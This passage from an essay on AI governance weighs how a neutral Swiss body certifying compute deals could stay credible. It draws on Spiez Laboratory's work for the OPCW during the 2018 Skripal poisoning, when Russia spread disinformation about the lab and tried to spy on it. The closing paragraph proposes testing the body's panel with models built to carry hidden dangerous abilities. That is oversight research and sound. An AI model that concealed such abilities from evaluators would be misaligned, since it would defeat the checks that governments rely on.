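The staff would also have ties to AI companies. Google employs several thousand people in Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened research offices there. The engineers who best understand the newest models have mostly worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares or expect to go back. The British institute advertises its staff's experience at leading laboratories, so it evidently thinks their expertise outweighs the drawbacks of these ties.

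A neutral signer probably cannot find experts with no ties to AI companies. It could recruit only academics, but many of them rely on company grants, donated computing or former students in industry. It could also bar its staff from working for AI companies for several years after they leave, but few people in their thirties would accept that on a public salary.

Balancing the ties is more realistic. The signer could hire people who had worked for Chinese developers alongside people from American ones, publish their financial interests and bar them from judging former employers. In Zurich, recruiting from American developers is easy, but recruiting from Chinese ones would be harder, particularly since ETH Zurich tightened its security screening of applicants in 2024 and Chinese students complained that it discriminated against them.

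### The Spiez Laboratory

In chemistry, Switzerland already has a technical body that hostile governments have to rely on. Spiez Laboratory analyses samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as one of its designated laboratories, and international tests regularly compare its competence with that of other laboratories. The laboratory belongs to the Swiss defence ministry. That did not disqualify it from OPCW work, but as a compute signer it would probably fail Buterin's requirement of no military affiliation.

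On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain blamed Russia and said the poison was Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. At Britain's request the OPCW took its own samples and sent them to designated laboratories. On 12 April it confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it.

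The OPCW does not name the laboratories it uses, but the Swiss government nearly revealed that Spiez was one of them. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) reports that when journalists asked on 27 March whether Switzerland would punish Moscow, the foreign ministry answered that it was awaiting the results of investigations.

DW reported that on 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had the laboratory's confidential results. He claimed they pointed to BZ, a chemical that the United States had once stockpiled and, according to him, Russia never had. The laboratory's spokesman told the Russian state agency TASS that it could neither confirm nor deny this because its contract forbade any comment (*Swiss Spiez Laboratory ‘bound to OPCW for confidentiality’, says spokesperson*).

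Four days later, the head of the OPCW rejected the claim, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* (2018). Intel Today's *Salisbury Incident* (2018) quotes Marc-Michael Blum, the head of the OPCW's own laboratory, who explained that a control sample had contained a chemical used to make BZ. His staff had prepared that sample as a routine check on the laboratories' work, and it was unrelated to the samples from Salisbury. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman called the explanation "disputable" and demanded all the data, The Moscow Times (2018) reported.

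Russia also seems to have tried to spy on the laboratory. The Independent's *Salisbury attack* (2018) reports that authorities stopped Russian agents who were on their way to Spiez with surveillance equipment, then sent them home without prosecution. The Dutch government later said it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers on 13 April, the day before Lavrov spoke. The laboratory also reported cyberattacks, including a fake conference invitation containing malware.

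The laboratory's analysis held up, and the OPCW stood by it. Spiez had several advantages that a compute signer could copy. It answered a narrow question about what was in a sample, other laboratories could check the answer, and it had no say in what happened next. But a signer would not have a larger organization to defend it, as Spiez did, so it should have the right to correct a false account of its evidence even when the evidence stays secret. It would need to do so promptly, because a four-day silence would take up most of the time between a warning and a signature.

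The blind samples are worth copying too. An outside body could regularly send the signer's panel a mix of harmless models and models with a hidden dangerous ability, and publish how many the panel identified correctly. Washington and Beijing would then know the panel's error rate before they had to rely on it. The results would be most convincing for dangers that somebody already knows how to build into a model. Chemists have an easier job because they can order a pure sample of almost any poison they are looking for, and nobody can yet do that for a new kind of AI failure.
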